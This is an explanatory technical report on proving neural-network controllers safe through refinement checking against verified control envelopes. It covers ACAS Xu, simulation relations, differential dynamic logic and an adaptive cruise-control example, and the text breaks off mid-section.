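# Checking that a neural controller refines its specification in a cyber-physical system

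## Neural controllers, hybrid systems and the idea of refinement

A neural controller is a trained neural network that maps the sensed state of a machine to a control action, such as a car's acceleration or an aircraft's turn. Engineers use them in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a tool for analysing these controllers. Software that senses and acts on a physical process is a cyber-physical system.

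Refinement checking is one way to prove that a neural controller is safe. An engineer writes a simpler description of the allowed behaviour and proves that description safe. A solver then checks that the description permits everything the network does. If the check succeeds, the safety proof also covers the network.

### The loop, the network and the model

Engineers call the physical process under control the plant and usually model it with differential equations. Sensors measure the plant's state, the controller turns the measurement into an action, and the action affects how the state evolves and therefore what the sensors measure next. The controller and plant together form a closed loop.

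ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a much-studied example. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes its control loop. Once a second, the controller receives the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and its own previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means do nothing. The plant is the pair of aircraft. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, and the new positions are used to compute the next second's inputs. In the prototype, 45 neural networks replace a lookup table about a thousand times their size.

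The neural controllers in this report are feed-forward networks, which pass their input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to every component. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs x unchanged. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on, the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). So a ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces.

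*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a worked example of a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Wherever y > x > 0, the same four neurons are on and the output is −x. Six neurons have 64 conceivable on-off patterns, but only seven occur across all inputs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so it has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, which helps explain why exact analysis takes so much computation.

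The controller acts in discrete steps while the aircraft moves continuously, so a model of the loop has to include both kinds of behavior. Such a model is called a hybrid system. Thomas Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (1996) uses a thermostat as its first example. In one common version, the heater has two modes. While it is off, the temperature x falls according to x′ = −x, and while it is on, the temperature rises according to x′ = 5 − x. The heater switches on when x drops to 1 and off when x reaches 3. Each switch changes the mode instantly but not the temperature. Replacing the switching rule with a neural network gives the kind of system considered here.

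### What tests and input-output properties leave open

Simulating a controller many times is the obvious way to check it, but can miss failures, as Bak and Tran showed with ACAS Xu. They tried to prove a rounded version of the system safe over its whole operating range, under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their exhaustive search instead found collisions, usually in under a minute, and these also occurred when they replayed the scenarios on the original networks.

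They then ran random simulations under the same assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. With the vertical separation shrinking over time, the average was 0.07, so at least nine batches in ten contained no collisions. The simulations also missed whole kinds of failure. In the shrinking-separation case, 150 million runs produced no collision with the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the exhaustive search found one at 964 feet per second.

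A rough calculation makes the shortfall less surprising. Each ACAS Xu network has five continuous inputs, so 1.5 million evenly spread points would cover only about 17 values per input. For distance, that is one value roughly every 3,600 feet, while a near mid-air collision is a horizontal miss of less than 500 feet. The comparison is crude because simulated flights pass through many states, but more computing power would help little, since doubling the resolution on every input takes 32 times as many points.

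In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a highway-driving network that had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but verification then found 11,059 input regions where the network can violate its specification.

An alternative is to prove a property of the network for all inputs at once. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the standard terms open-loop verification, which certifies the network in isolation, and closed-loop verification, which covers the network together with the system's dynamics. Open-loop results can be strong. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

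That statement is true for every input in a continuous region, but it does not rule out a collision. In one of Bak and Tran's examples, the intruder comes into range, the system immediately commands a turn, and the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A property of this kind requires only a turn. Whether the turn is enough depends on how the aircraft responds over the following seconds and on later advisories, and a statement about a single execution of the network covers neither. In another example, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path and the system steers it back in.

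According to Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, the specification for a network alone is usually a condition on its outputs, whereas the specification for a control system is a condition on the states of the plant.

Still, the right input-output property can be enough if someone derives it from the plant. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, using a simplified model of the body. After a dose, the drug's concentration in the blood climbs to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak follows from the patient's absorption and elimination rates. The property requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the proposed dose never exceed the safe limit. It involves only the network's input and output, so a network verifier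 can check it. If it holds, the patient stays within the limit until the next dose, and the same argument applies to every later dose, as long as each dose has time to peak before the next. Sirman and colleagues proved separately, in the proof assistant Rocq, that the property implies safety for the whole course of treatment.

They found their condition by thinking about pharmacology. Refinement gives a more general recipe for finding such conditions.

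### Refinement as inclusion of behaviours

A concrete system refines an abstract one if the abstract system allows every behaviour of the concrete one. In the logic that Prebet and colleagues use, a program α refines a program β from some starting state if β can reach every state that α can reach from there. The definition has several formal variants, with different guarantees. The basic argument is that if no behaviour of β leads to a collision, and every behaviour of α is also a behaviour of β, then no behaviour of α leads to a collision.

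For a safety proof to carry over to the original system, the verified system must include every behavior of the original. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of ACAS Xu safe after restricting the own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. But they point out that this does not establish that the original system is safe, because it can do things that the rounded one cannot.

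Several kinds of description can play the abstract part:

- A control envelope is a nondeterministic controller that describes all the actions proved safe in each state. For a car following another car, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use an envelope that always allows full braking, and allows other accelerations only if a further constraint holds. Inside the envelope, training can optimise for comfort or energy use.
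- A conventional controller can serve when the network is meant to replace it. Katz and colleagues found an input on which one ACAS Xu network disagreed with the original lookup table. Since a compressed table will rarely match the original exactly, checks of this kind normally need a tolerance.
- A finite abstraction divides the continuous states into finitely many cells and records which cells can follow which. Bak and Tran cite an analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, that needed 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, most of it spent on the networks.
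- A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose contracts whose assumptions cover such things as sensor quality and delay, and whose guarantees cover such things as the admissible range of outputs. They stress that writing down a contract proves nothing by itself.

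### A car on a line

Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a deliberately unrealistic car, which is small enough to check by hand. The car is at position p on a line and has to keep p > 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, with immediate effect, and runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope and the plant are two short hybrid programs (a hybrid program is a hybrid system written as a program):

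- Envelope: `v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)`
- Plant: `t := 0; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T`

The envelope assigns any value to v, then discards the choice unless p + Tv > 0. The plant resets a clock t and lets the car move at velocity v for at most T seconds. p + Tv is the car's position after the longest possible wait. Because the car moves at constant velocity, the test guarantees that p stays positive the whole time, so p > 0 holds again at the start of the next cycle. A condition that every cycle preserves is called an invariant.

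A network with input p and output v refines the envelope if its output satisfies p + Tv > 0 for every p > 0. This condition no longer contains the differential equation, so checking it is an open-loop query, which involves only the network's inputs and outputs.

Take T = 0.5 and the one-neuron network v = −k·ReLU(p), which drives the car towards zero, faster the further away it is. For p > 0 the neuron is on, so v = −kp and

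p + Tv = p − 0.5kp = p(1 − k/2).

With k = 1 this equals p/2, which is positive for every positive p. The network stays within the envelope. Even if the controller always waits the full half second, a car starting at 1 goes to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, without ever reaching zero.

With k = 3 the expression equals −p/2, which is negative for every positive p. At p = 1, for example, the network outputs v = −3, and p + Tv = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The car reaches zero after a third of a second, possibly before the controller runs again. The threshold is k = 2, where the car can land exactly on zero, which the envelope also forbids.

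A car can leave the envelope without crashing. If the controller with k = 3 ran every 0.2 seconds, the car would go from 1 to 0.4 to 0.16 and stay positive forever. The envelope has to allow for the longest permitted delay, so a failed check means that the safety proof does not apply, and someone has to find out whether an accident can happen. The check also covers only states with p > 0. For p ≤ 0 the neuron is off, so v is 0 and p + Tv > 0 fails for any k. This is harmless because a car that starts at a positive position and obeys the envelope never reaches those states.

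A single test would have caught k = 3. It is easy to build a network for which that isn't true. Add three neurons to the safe network:

v = −ReLU(p) − 2000·ReLU(p − 1) + 4000·ReLU(p − 1.001) − 2000·ReLU(p − 1.002).

The extra terms cancel everywhere except between 1 and 1.002, where they produce a downward spike. At p = 1.001 the velocity is about −3 and p + Tv is about −0.5, as bad as before. But the network violates the envelope only on an interval about 0.001 wide, so a tester who tries 1,000 random positions between 0 and 10 has roughly a 90% chance of missing it. The weights are contrived, but the network has only five linear pieces, and p + Tv is a straight line on each of them, so checking the pieces one at a time is certain to find the violation.

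### Other meanings of "refinement"

The verification literature also uses "refinement" in the name of a search technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. An analysis tool starts with a coarse model of a system and looks for a violation. If it finds one that the real system cannot reproduce, it makes the model finer and tries again. Katz and colleagues describe an early application to neural networks, which replaced smooth activation functions with piecewise-linear approximations and improved the approximations after each spurious counterexample. It handled at most 20 hidden neurons. Bak and Tran do something similar when they repeatedly halve their rounding steps for position, speed and heading. Refinement in this sense is something an analyst does to a model, whereas refinement as inclusion is a relation that may hold between a controller and its specification. The two often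 appear in the same paper, since a solver may use the search technique to decide whether the relation holds.

Software engineers also speak of stepwise refinement, for example in the modelling method Event-B. A developer starts from an abstract description and adds detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version refines the previous one. Refinement again means inclusion of behaviours, but the developer designs every stage with its proof in mind. Training a network produces a set of weights without such stages, so the check has to connect the weights to the specification afterwards. Prebet and colleagues combine the two approaches. They adapt the envelope by hand to the format of the network's outputs, prove that this step is a refinement, and use a solver for the comparison with the weights.

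## What refinement relations guarantee

A concrete system refines an abstract one if the abstract system allows every behaviour of the concrete system. "Behaviour" can mean the set of states a system can reach, the order in which it reaches them, or that order together with the options it has left at each point. These meanings give refinement relations of different strength, and some are much easier to check than others.

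### Reachable states, traces and simulation

The definitions use transition systems. A transition system has a set of states, some of them initial; a transition relation → between states; and a map H that gives each state an observation. *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate, 2015) also labels transitions with control actions. The definitions below omit these labels because the controller in a closed loop has already chosen the action. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows transitions. Its trace is the corresponding sequence of observations. The states can be continuous. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) turns a differential equation into a transition system by letting each transition stand for the motion over some length of time.

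Let C be the concrete system and A the abstract one, with the same kind of observations.

- Inclusion of reachable states: every observation that occurs in some trace of C also occurs in some trace of A.
- Trace inclusion: every trace of C is a trace of A.
- Simulation: there is a relation R between states of C and states of A that meets three conditions. (1) Every initial state c of C has an initial state a of A with (c, a) ∈ R. (2) If (c, a) ∈ R, then H(c) = H(a). (3) If (c, a) ∈ R and c → c′, then A has a transition a → a′ with (c′, a′) ∈ R.
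- ε-approximate simulation: the same, except that condition (2) only asks the distance between H(c) and H(a) to be at most ε.

A simulation implies trace inclusion. For any run of C, condition (1) gives a state in A related to the run's first state, condition (3) matches each successive step with a step of A, and condition (2) makes the observations agree, so A has a run with the same trace. Trace inclusion also implies inclusion of reachable states. Neither converse holds in general.

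*Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) gives the example of the differential equations x′ = 1 and x′ = 2, which reach the same values of x from the same start, though the second takes half the time. Suppose x is the position of a car that starts at 0. The property "x never exceeds 10" does not distinguish the two equations, but "x is at most 10 after eight seconds" holds only for the first. The observations must therefore include a clock if a property mentions time.

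The difference between trace inclusion and simulation lies in when a system makes its choices. Consider two collision-avoidance systems that give an alert and then turn left or right for good:

- C: clear → alert, then alert → left or alert → right.
- A: clear → alert₁ or clear → alert₂, then alert₁ → left and alert₂ → right.

Both alert₁ and alert₂ produce the observation "alert", so C and A have the same two traces. But A's direction is already fixed when it gives the alert, while C can still take either one. *Strategic Dominance* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2024) calls this pattern, a(b + c) against ab + ac, the standard example.

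An algorithm that Girard and Pappas describe shows that A does not simulate C. It starts with all pairs of states that have equal observations, and repeatedly deletes any pair in which C has a step that A can't match. It first deletes (alert, alert₁), because C can turn right and A can't, and (alert, alert₂), because C can turn left and A can't. C's step from clear to alert then has no match, so the algorithm also deletes (clear, clear), which leaves C's initial state without a partner. C does simulate A, however, because C's single alert state can match every step from either of A's alert states.

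Simulation can fail even when the traces match, but people use it mostly because it is easier to check than trace inclusion. Girard and Pappas note that, for finite systems, checking simulation takes polynomial time, while checking trace inclusion is computationally demanding. For most infinite systems, they note, checking trace inclusion is infeasible. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) cites a known result that whenever trace inclusion holds, it can be proved by combining an ordinary (forward) simulation with a backward one, which works from end states towards initial states. Henzinger and colleagues define a relation strictly between simulation and trace inclusion, which compares the deterministic implementations that each system permits, and give a doubly exponential algorithm for checking it.

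For control envelopes, the gap usually doesn't arise. There is no gap when A's current state and next observation determine A's next state, which they always do if the observation is the whole state. The envelope for the car on a line allows many velocities, but position and velocity are both visible, so the observation identifies the envelope's state. R can then pair each state with itself, and condition (3) requires only that the envelope allow every transition the network can cause.

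### Why safety carries over

Let N be the neural controller, E the envelope and P the plant. Suppose N refines E, meaning that whenever N can take a state s to a state s′, E can too.

1. Sequencing. If N followed by P takes s to s″, there is a state s′ in between, with N going from s to s′ and P going from s′ to s″. E can also go from s to s′. So E followed by P takes s to s″.
2. Looping. A run of the network's loop is a finite number of cycles of N followed by P. By step 1, each of them is also a cycle of E followed by P, so the whole run is a run of the envelope's loop.
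3. Transfer. If a property holds at the end of every run of the envelope's loop, it holds at the end of every run of the network's loop, since those runs are among them.

Checking refinement doesn't require solving or even knowing the plant's differential equation. The difficult reasoning about motion is in the envelope's safety proof, which is needed only once.

The property in step 3 concerns the states in which runs end, but a car must also be safe throughout a run. The loop may end after any number of cycles, and the plant may stop at any moment up to T, so every intermediate state is the end of some shorter run and the property covers it too.

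If the envelope's loop has an invariant J that holds at the start, N needs to refine E only in states where J holds. The network's first cycle starts in such a state, so it is also a cycle of the envelope's loop and ends in a state where J holds. The same is true of every later cycle, so the loop never reaches a state where N wasn't compared with E. This is why the check on the car could ignore p ≤ 0. Teuber and colleagues use the same argument to restrict their solver to states that satisfy the invariant.

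Prebet and Platzer make each of these steps an axiom of differential refinement logic, in which "α refines β" is a formula. Their version also lets the two plants differ. The proof must then also show that the concrete plant refines the abstract plant after every action the concrete controller can take. This additional proof is trivial when the plants are identical, but the refinement check then provides no evidence that the plant model fits the real car.

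### Chains of refinements and their tolerances

Exact refinement is transitive because inclusion is. If N refines E₁ and E₁ refines E₂, then N refines E₂. Simulations also compose. The composed simulation relates a state c of N to a state a of E₂ whenever some state b of E₁ is a partner of both.

This allows an engineer to prove safety on a convenient model and then move to a realistic one in stages. Prebet and Platzer illustrate it with a car that must stop before a wall. In the event-triggered model, the controller always runs before a critical event occurs. That makes the proof easier, but no real controller has such perfect timing. In the time-triggered model, the controller runs at least once every T seconds. If the time-triggered model refines the event-triggered one, it is also safe, and so is a network that refines the time-triggered controller. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control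 Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) extends simulation to layers of different kinds, such as differential equations for a robot's motors and a finite-state machine for its route, with a contract at each boundary.

Approximate relations need more care because each cycle can add error. Suppose a controller halves a car's distance to a target at position 1 in every cycle, so the model moves from x to 1 + (x − 1)/2. The real car follows the same formula with an error of up to 0.1 per cycle. A real position y is related to a model position x if |y − x| ≤ 0.2. If they are related, the next cycle halves the gap to at most 0.1 and adds at most 0.1 of new error, so the gap is still at most 0.2. The model therefore simulates the car with ε = 0.2 for any number of cycles.

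Halving is essential to this. If the controller moved the car forward by a fixed distance each time, the error could grow by 0.1 per cycle, and no finite ε would work. Condition (3) distinguishes staying close over time from being close in each individual step.

The induction from the exact case still works. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) carries it out for a one-sided relation, in which the concrete output may exceed the abstract one by at most ε. But safety now requires a margin. According to *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016), the concrete system is safe if the abstract system's reachable states are more than ε away from the unsafe ones. In the example, a model car that starts at or beyond 1 never goes below 1, so the real car never goes below 0.8 and p > 0 always holds. If the target is 0.1 and the car starts there, the model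 still satisfies p > 0 forever, but the real car can be at 0 after one cycle.

The tolerances of chained approximate simulations add up. If B simulates C with tolerance ε₁ and A simulates B with tolerance ε₂, then A simulates C with tolerance ε₁ + ε₂. The proof composes the two relations as before and applies the triangle inequality to the observations. This bound cannot be improved in general. For example, three systems with constant outputs 0, 0.2 and 0.5 have tolerances of 0.2 and 0.3 between neighbours and exactly 0.5 between the first and last. So "simulates with tolerance ε" is not transitive for a fixed ε above zero, and each added layer of approximation reduces the safety margin.

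*Control Systems with Model Hierarchies* (She, Hanks and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for controllers designed on a simple model and transferred through a series of more detailed ones. The outputs of the first and last models differ by at most the sum of the bounds for the individual steps. If the controller keeps the simple model within some error of a reference signal, the most detailed model stays within that error plus the sum. The bounds can vary over time, and they shrink when the dynamics damp out old differences fast enough, much as halving did for the car. In the paper's simulations of a building's heating and cooling, a controller designed on the coarsest model kept the finest one within 0.2°C of a changing target temperature.

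Transferring a controller from the simple model to the detailed one requires variants such as alternating simulation, because the detailed model must be able to match the choices made on the simple one. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) recommends ordinary approximate simulation for verification and alternating approximate simulation for building controllers.

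### Programs that block

A program with no runs refines every program, since it has no behaviour that could fall outside the specification. It also satisfies every safety property. Passing either check can therefore be seriously misleading in practice, because the program may have no runs.

Recall the car with T = 0.5 and the controller v = −3p, which can drive it through zero. Append a test:

`v := −3p; ?(p + T·v > 0)`

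A failed test discards the run, and this test fails for every positive p, so the program has no runs from those states. The program therefore refines the envelope, and "p > 0 after every run" is true of it. But when the test fails on a physical car, the car keeps moving at whatever velocity its motor has.

For this reason the model has to represent the network as a total function, one that gives an output for every input. The program does this with the assignment `v := g(p)` and no test after it. Teuber and colleagues define the network as a function on all real input vectors and use a program that computes exactly this function. The program then always has a run, and if its output violates the envelope, the check fails as it should.

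Transition systems have the same problem. A state with no outgoing transitions trivially satisfies condition (3) of simulation and contributes no infinite traces. Girard and Pappas assume that no such states exist, as do Haesaert and colleagues. Blocking in the envelope is less dangerous because if the envelope allows no action in some state, the network still outputs one, and the refinement check fails there.

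The worst place for blocking is the plant, because both loops share it. Suppose someone adds p > 0 to the condition under which the car may keep moving:

`t := 0; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ p > 0`

The condition after `&` stops the motion as soon as it would become false, so in this model time stops just before every crash, and every reachable state has p > 0 whatever the controller does. The mistake is easy to miss because the condition looks like a harmless statement of where the car ought to be. Comparing N with E can't expose it, since both run with the same faulty plant model. The modeller has to establish separately that after every allowed action, time can continue until the controller is due to run again. In the original model it can, because only the clock limits the motion.

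### Safety without progress

A network whose weights and constants are all zero outputs v = 0 everywhere. For the car on a line, p + T·0 = p, which is positive whenever p is, so this network refines the envelope. The car is safe but never moves. A network that always brakes also satisfies the car-following envelope of Teuber and colleagues.

Eventually reaching a destination is a liveness property. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the usual distinction between safety and liveness. A safety violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of steps. For example, a car that has stood still for an hour could still set off and reach its destination.

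Refinement preserves both safety and liveness properties, because both are properties of single traces. If every infinite trace of A has such a property and the traces of C are among them, every trace of C has it too. But an envelope seldom guarantees progress. It allows the car to reach position 10 without forcing it to. The network keeps only some of the envelope's runs, so it may lose behavior that the envelope allows but doesn't require.

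One could try to force progress by tightening the envelope's test to

`?(p + T·v > 0 ∧ (p ≥ 10 ∨ v ≥ 1))`

Now the car must drive at a speed of at least 1 until it reaches 10, so it should arrive within ten seconds. The model still doesn't guarantee this, because its loop may stop after any number of cycles. Even in an infinite run the car may not move, since the plant may stop after zero seconds in each cycle. These short runs allowed a statement about the ends of runs to cover every intermediate state, but a proof of liveness must exclude them and consider only infinite runs on which the clock grows without limit. On those runs the tightened envelope guarantees arrival, and so does any network that refines it.

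Some definitions of simulation let A match one step of C with several steps or none, which helps when C works in finer detail. However, C might then take internal steps forever while A takes none. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for concurrent programs with infinite traces, this kind of forward simulation fails to preserve certain liveness properties of sets of runs. The paper adds a progress condition to fix this. The step-for-step definition used above doesn't have this problem.

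### Properties that compare several runs

Some requirements concern the set of all runs and can't be judged one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties, and their main example is confidentiality. One system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret bit. Each of its runs is also a run of the first system, so it refines the first system. But it leaks the secret completely, because it lacks the runs that kept the first system confidential, in which the output differs from the secret.

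Refinement may not preserve a limit on an average. Suppose a specification allows two runs, with response times of 0.2 and 1.4 seconds. Their mean is 0.8 seconds, which satisfies a limit of one second. An implementation that keeps only the slow run still refines the specification, but its mean is 1.4 seconds, which exceeds the limit.

According to Clarkson and Schneider, refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that stay true when runs are removed. These include some requirements on pairs of runs, such as robustness, which matters for neural networks. One form of robustness requires that two runs with nearly equal sensor readings always get nearly equal actions. Removing runs can't create a violating pair, so a refinement of a robust system is robust. But a typical envelope isn't robust in this sense, because it allows very different actions in the same state, so the network's robustness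 must be proved separately.

Preserving every hyperproperty requires a much stronger relation. For compilers, *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) shows that this is equivalent to the compiled program having exactly the same behaviours as the source. A neural controller can't meet that standard when the envelope allows it a choice of actions, because it picks only one in each state.

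## From a proved control envelope to a condition on the network

VerSAILLE (Teuber et al., 2024) derives a condition on a network's inputs and outputs from a control envelope that has been proved safe. If a network satisfies the condition, the envelope's safety guarantee also applies to it, however long the system runs. The method relies on a single logic that can describe the envelope, the plant and the network.

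### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid programs. These programs have seven building blocks:

| Program | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `x := e` | gives x the value of e |
| `x := *` | gives x an arbitrary real value |
| `?Q` | continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
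| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β |
| `α; β` | runs α, then β |
| `α*` | repeats α any finite number of times, possibly zero |

The formulas of the logic are those of real arithmetic, plus two kinds that refer to programs. `[α]P` means that P is true after every run of α, and `⟨α⟩P` means that P is true after at least one run. The safety of a control loop has the form

`φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ`

where φ describes the initial states and ψ the safe ones. The star puts no bound on the number of cycles, so a proof of this formula covers unlimited time.

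A proof removes the program constructs one by one until only arithmetic is left. Some of the axioms for this are:

- `[α; β]P ↔ [α][β]P`
- `[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P`
- `[x := *]P ↔ ∀x P`
- `[?Q]P ↔ (Q → P)`

Proving a property of a loop requires an invariant J such that φ implies J, J implies `[ctrl; plant]J`, and J implies ψ. For the car on a line, J is p > 0. The axioms reduce the second condition to the arithmetic statement that if p > 0 and p + Tv > 0, then p + sv > 0 for every s between 0 and T.

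This reduction uses p + sv, the solution of the differential equation. The equations of many plants have no closed-form solution, and for those the logic has axioms for reasoning from derivatives instead. One of these axioms implies that a quantity keeps its initial value if its derivative is zero throughout the motion.

KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for this logic. Its axioms are individual formulas, and a single substitution rule produces all their instances, so little code has to be trusted. Automated proof strategies, called tactics, run outside this kernel. A bug in a tactic can make a proof attempt fail, but can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Foster, Huerta y Munive and Struth (2019), in *Differential Hoare Logics and Refinement Calculi for Hybrid Systems with Isabelle/HOL*, built an alternative inside a general-purpose proof assistant. They found that standard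 program logic needed only one more axiom, and standard refinement calculus one more rule, to handle differential equations in simple hybrid programs.

### Refinement as a formula

Differential refinement logic adds the formula `α ≤ β` for "α refines β". It can be true in some states and false in others, and it combines freely with the rest of the logic. For example, `J → α ≤ β` says that α refines β wherever J holds, and `[γ](α ≤ β)` says that α refines β after every run of γ. Prebet and Platzer give axioms that include these:

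- Transfer: `α ≤ β → ([β]P → [α]P)`
- Sequence: `(α ≤ γ ∧ [α](β ≤ δ)) → (α; β ≤ γ; δ)`
- Loop: `[α*](α ≤ β) → α* ≤ β*`
- Choice: `(α ≤ β ∨ α ≤ γ) → α ≤ β ∪ γ`

The choice axiom holds in only one direction. A program that sets x to either 0 or 1 refines `x := 0 ∪ x := 1` but refines neither branch alone.

For controllers without loops or differential equations, refinement reduces to arithmetic. A formula over the old values x and the new values x⁺ of its variables can describe each controller, and proving the refinement means showing that the concrete controller's formula implies the abstract controller's. Tarski showed that such implications are decidable. Prebet and Platzer extend decidability to whole control loops, provided that running the abstract controller twice in a row reaches no state that a single run cannot, and that a remaining statement about the plants is decidable. They added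 the core of the logic to KeYmaera X's kernel in four hours, with about 300 lines of code.

### The cruise control envelope

Teuber and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as their running example. A car follows another car that drives at constant velocity. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when the cars get closer) and a the relative acceleration, which the controller sets. The controller runs at least once every T seconds and must keep p > 0. B is the strongest braking and A the strongest acceleration towards the car in front.

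The paper is inconsistent about the sign of a. In the main text, the plant has v′ = −a and the envelope brakes with a := −B. The two minus signs cancel, so v rises and the gap closes more slowly, as it should. But the monitor printed shortly afterwards always permits a = B, which in the same plant would be full acceleration towards the car in front. The constraints in the paper's appendix show which convention to use. They predict a gap of p + Tv + ½T²a and a velocity of v + Ta after T seconds, which is correct only if v′ = a. Full braking is then a = B, and the monitor is right. With that sign throughout, the model is

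- Envelope: `a := B ∪ (a := 0; ?C₀) ∪ (a := *; ?(−A ≤ a ≤ B ∧ C₁))`
- Plant: `c := 0; p′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T`

with these constraints and invariant from the appendix:

- C₀: 2B(p + Tv) > v²
- C₁: 2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)² ∧ (−v > Ta ∨ v > 0 ∨ v² < 2ap)
- J: p > 0 ∧ 2Bp ≥ v²

The printed range for a is −B ≤ a ≤ A, which also belongs to the other convention. It makes no difference in the experiments, where A = B = 100. (In metres and seconds, that would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so this is a benchmark rather than a model of a real car.)

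Under the invariant, the gap is at least v²/(2B), the distance the car needs to stop closing in under full braking. To see why the envelope preserves this, let h = 2Bp − v². Its derivative is 2Bv − 2va = 2v(B − a). Under full braking the derivative is zero, so h stays constant. Under weaker braking or acceleration, h falls while the gap is closing and rises while it is opening. The first half of C₁ ensures that h is still positive at the end of the cycle. The second half covers a car that stops closing in partway through the cycle. This happens at time −v/a, when the gap is at its smallest, p − v²/(2a). C₁ requires that this time come after the cycle ends, that the gap already be opening, or that the smallest gap be positive.

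The invariant as printed fails on its boundary. If B = 100, p = 18 and v = −60, then 2Bp and v² are both 3,600. Full braking brings both the gap and the relative velocity to zero after 0.6 seconds, so p > 0 is false at that moment. Replacing ≥ with > in J repairs the proof. This change doesn't make the condition on the network harder to meet, because the stricter invariant contains fewer states.

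### From the envelope to a monitor

The next step is to turn the envelope from a program into a formula that judges a single action. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016 for checking controllers while they run, derives such a formula, called a controller monitor. It relates the old values of the variables to the new ones. A monitor M is correct if the formula

`M → ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺)`

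is valid, where x stands for all the variables that the controller writes. So whenever M is true, the envelope has a run that produces exactly the new values.

For cruise control, the derivation is short. There is a run of `a := B` that ends with a = a⁺ only if a⁺ = B. For `a := 0; ?C₀`, the new value must be 0 and C₀ must hold. For the last branch, a⁺ must be in the permitted range and satisfy C₁. The choice between branches becomes "or", which gives

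M: a⁺ = B ∨ (a⁺ = 0 ∧ C₀) ∨ (−A ≤ a⁺ ≤ B ∧ C₁⁺)

where C₁⁺ is C₁ with a⁺ in place of a. The monitor also requires p and v to stay unchanged, since a controller can't move the car instantaneously.

Suppose T = 0.1, as in the experiments, and a car has p = 20 and v = −60. The car needs a distance of 18 to stop closing in, so it is inside the invariant. It isn't allowed to coast, because 2B(p + Tv) is 2,800, which is less than v² = 3,600. Solving C₁ for a⁺ shows that the monitor accepts outputs from about 64.8 to 100, so the network has to brake at roughly two thirds of full strength or more.

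This example also shows that the sign of a matters. In a plant with v′ = −a, the monitor would accept an output of 100, and after one cycle the car would have a velocity of −70 and a gap of 13.5, but it would need a gap of 24.5 to avoid a collision.

The band of acceptable actions narrows as the car approaches the edge of the invariant. When the gap is closing, the first half of C₁ is equivalent to B − a < h/(2d), where d is the distance by which the gap closes during the cycle. As h goes to zero, only full braking remains acceptable. A network that only approximates full braking will fail the check near the edge unless its output saturates there, for instance because the designer clips it at B.

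### The network as a program

To say that the network refines the envelope, the logic needs a program that behaves like the network. Teuber and colleagues call this program the nondeterministic mirror. It has the form

`a⁺ := *; ?K; a := a⁺`

where K is a formula that is true exactly when a⁺ is the network's output for the inputs p and v. The program guesses an output, discards every wrong guess and assigns the right one.

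K describes the network neuron by neuron. The one-neuron network v = −k·ReLU(p) from the car on a line has the formula

∃u (((p ≥ 0 ∧ u = p) ∨ (p < 0 ∧ u = 0)) ∧ v⁺ = −ku)

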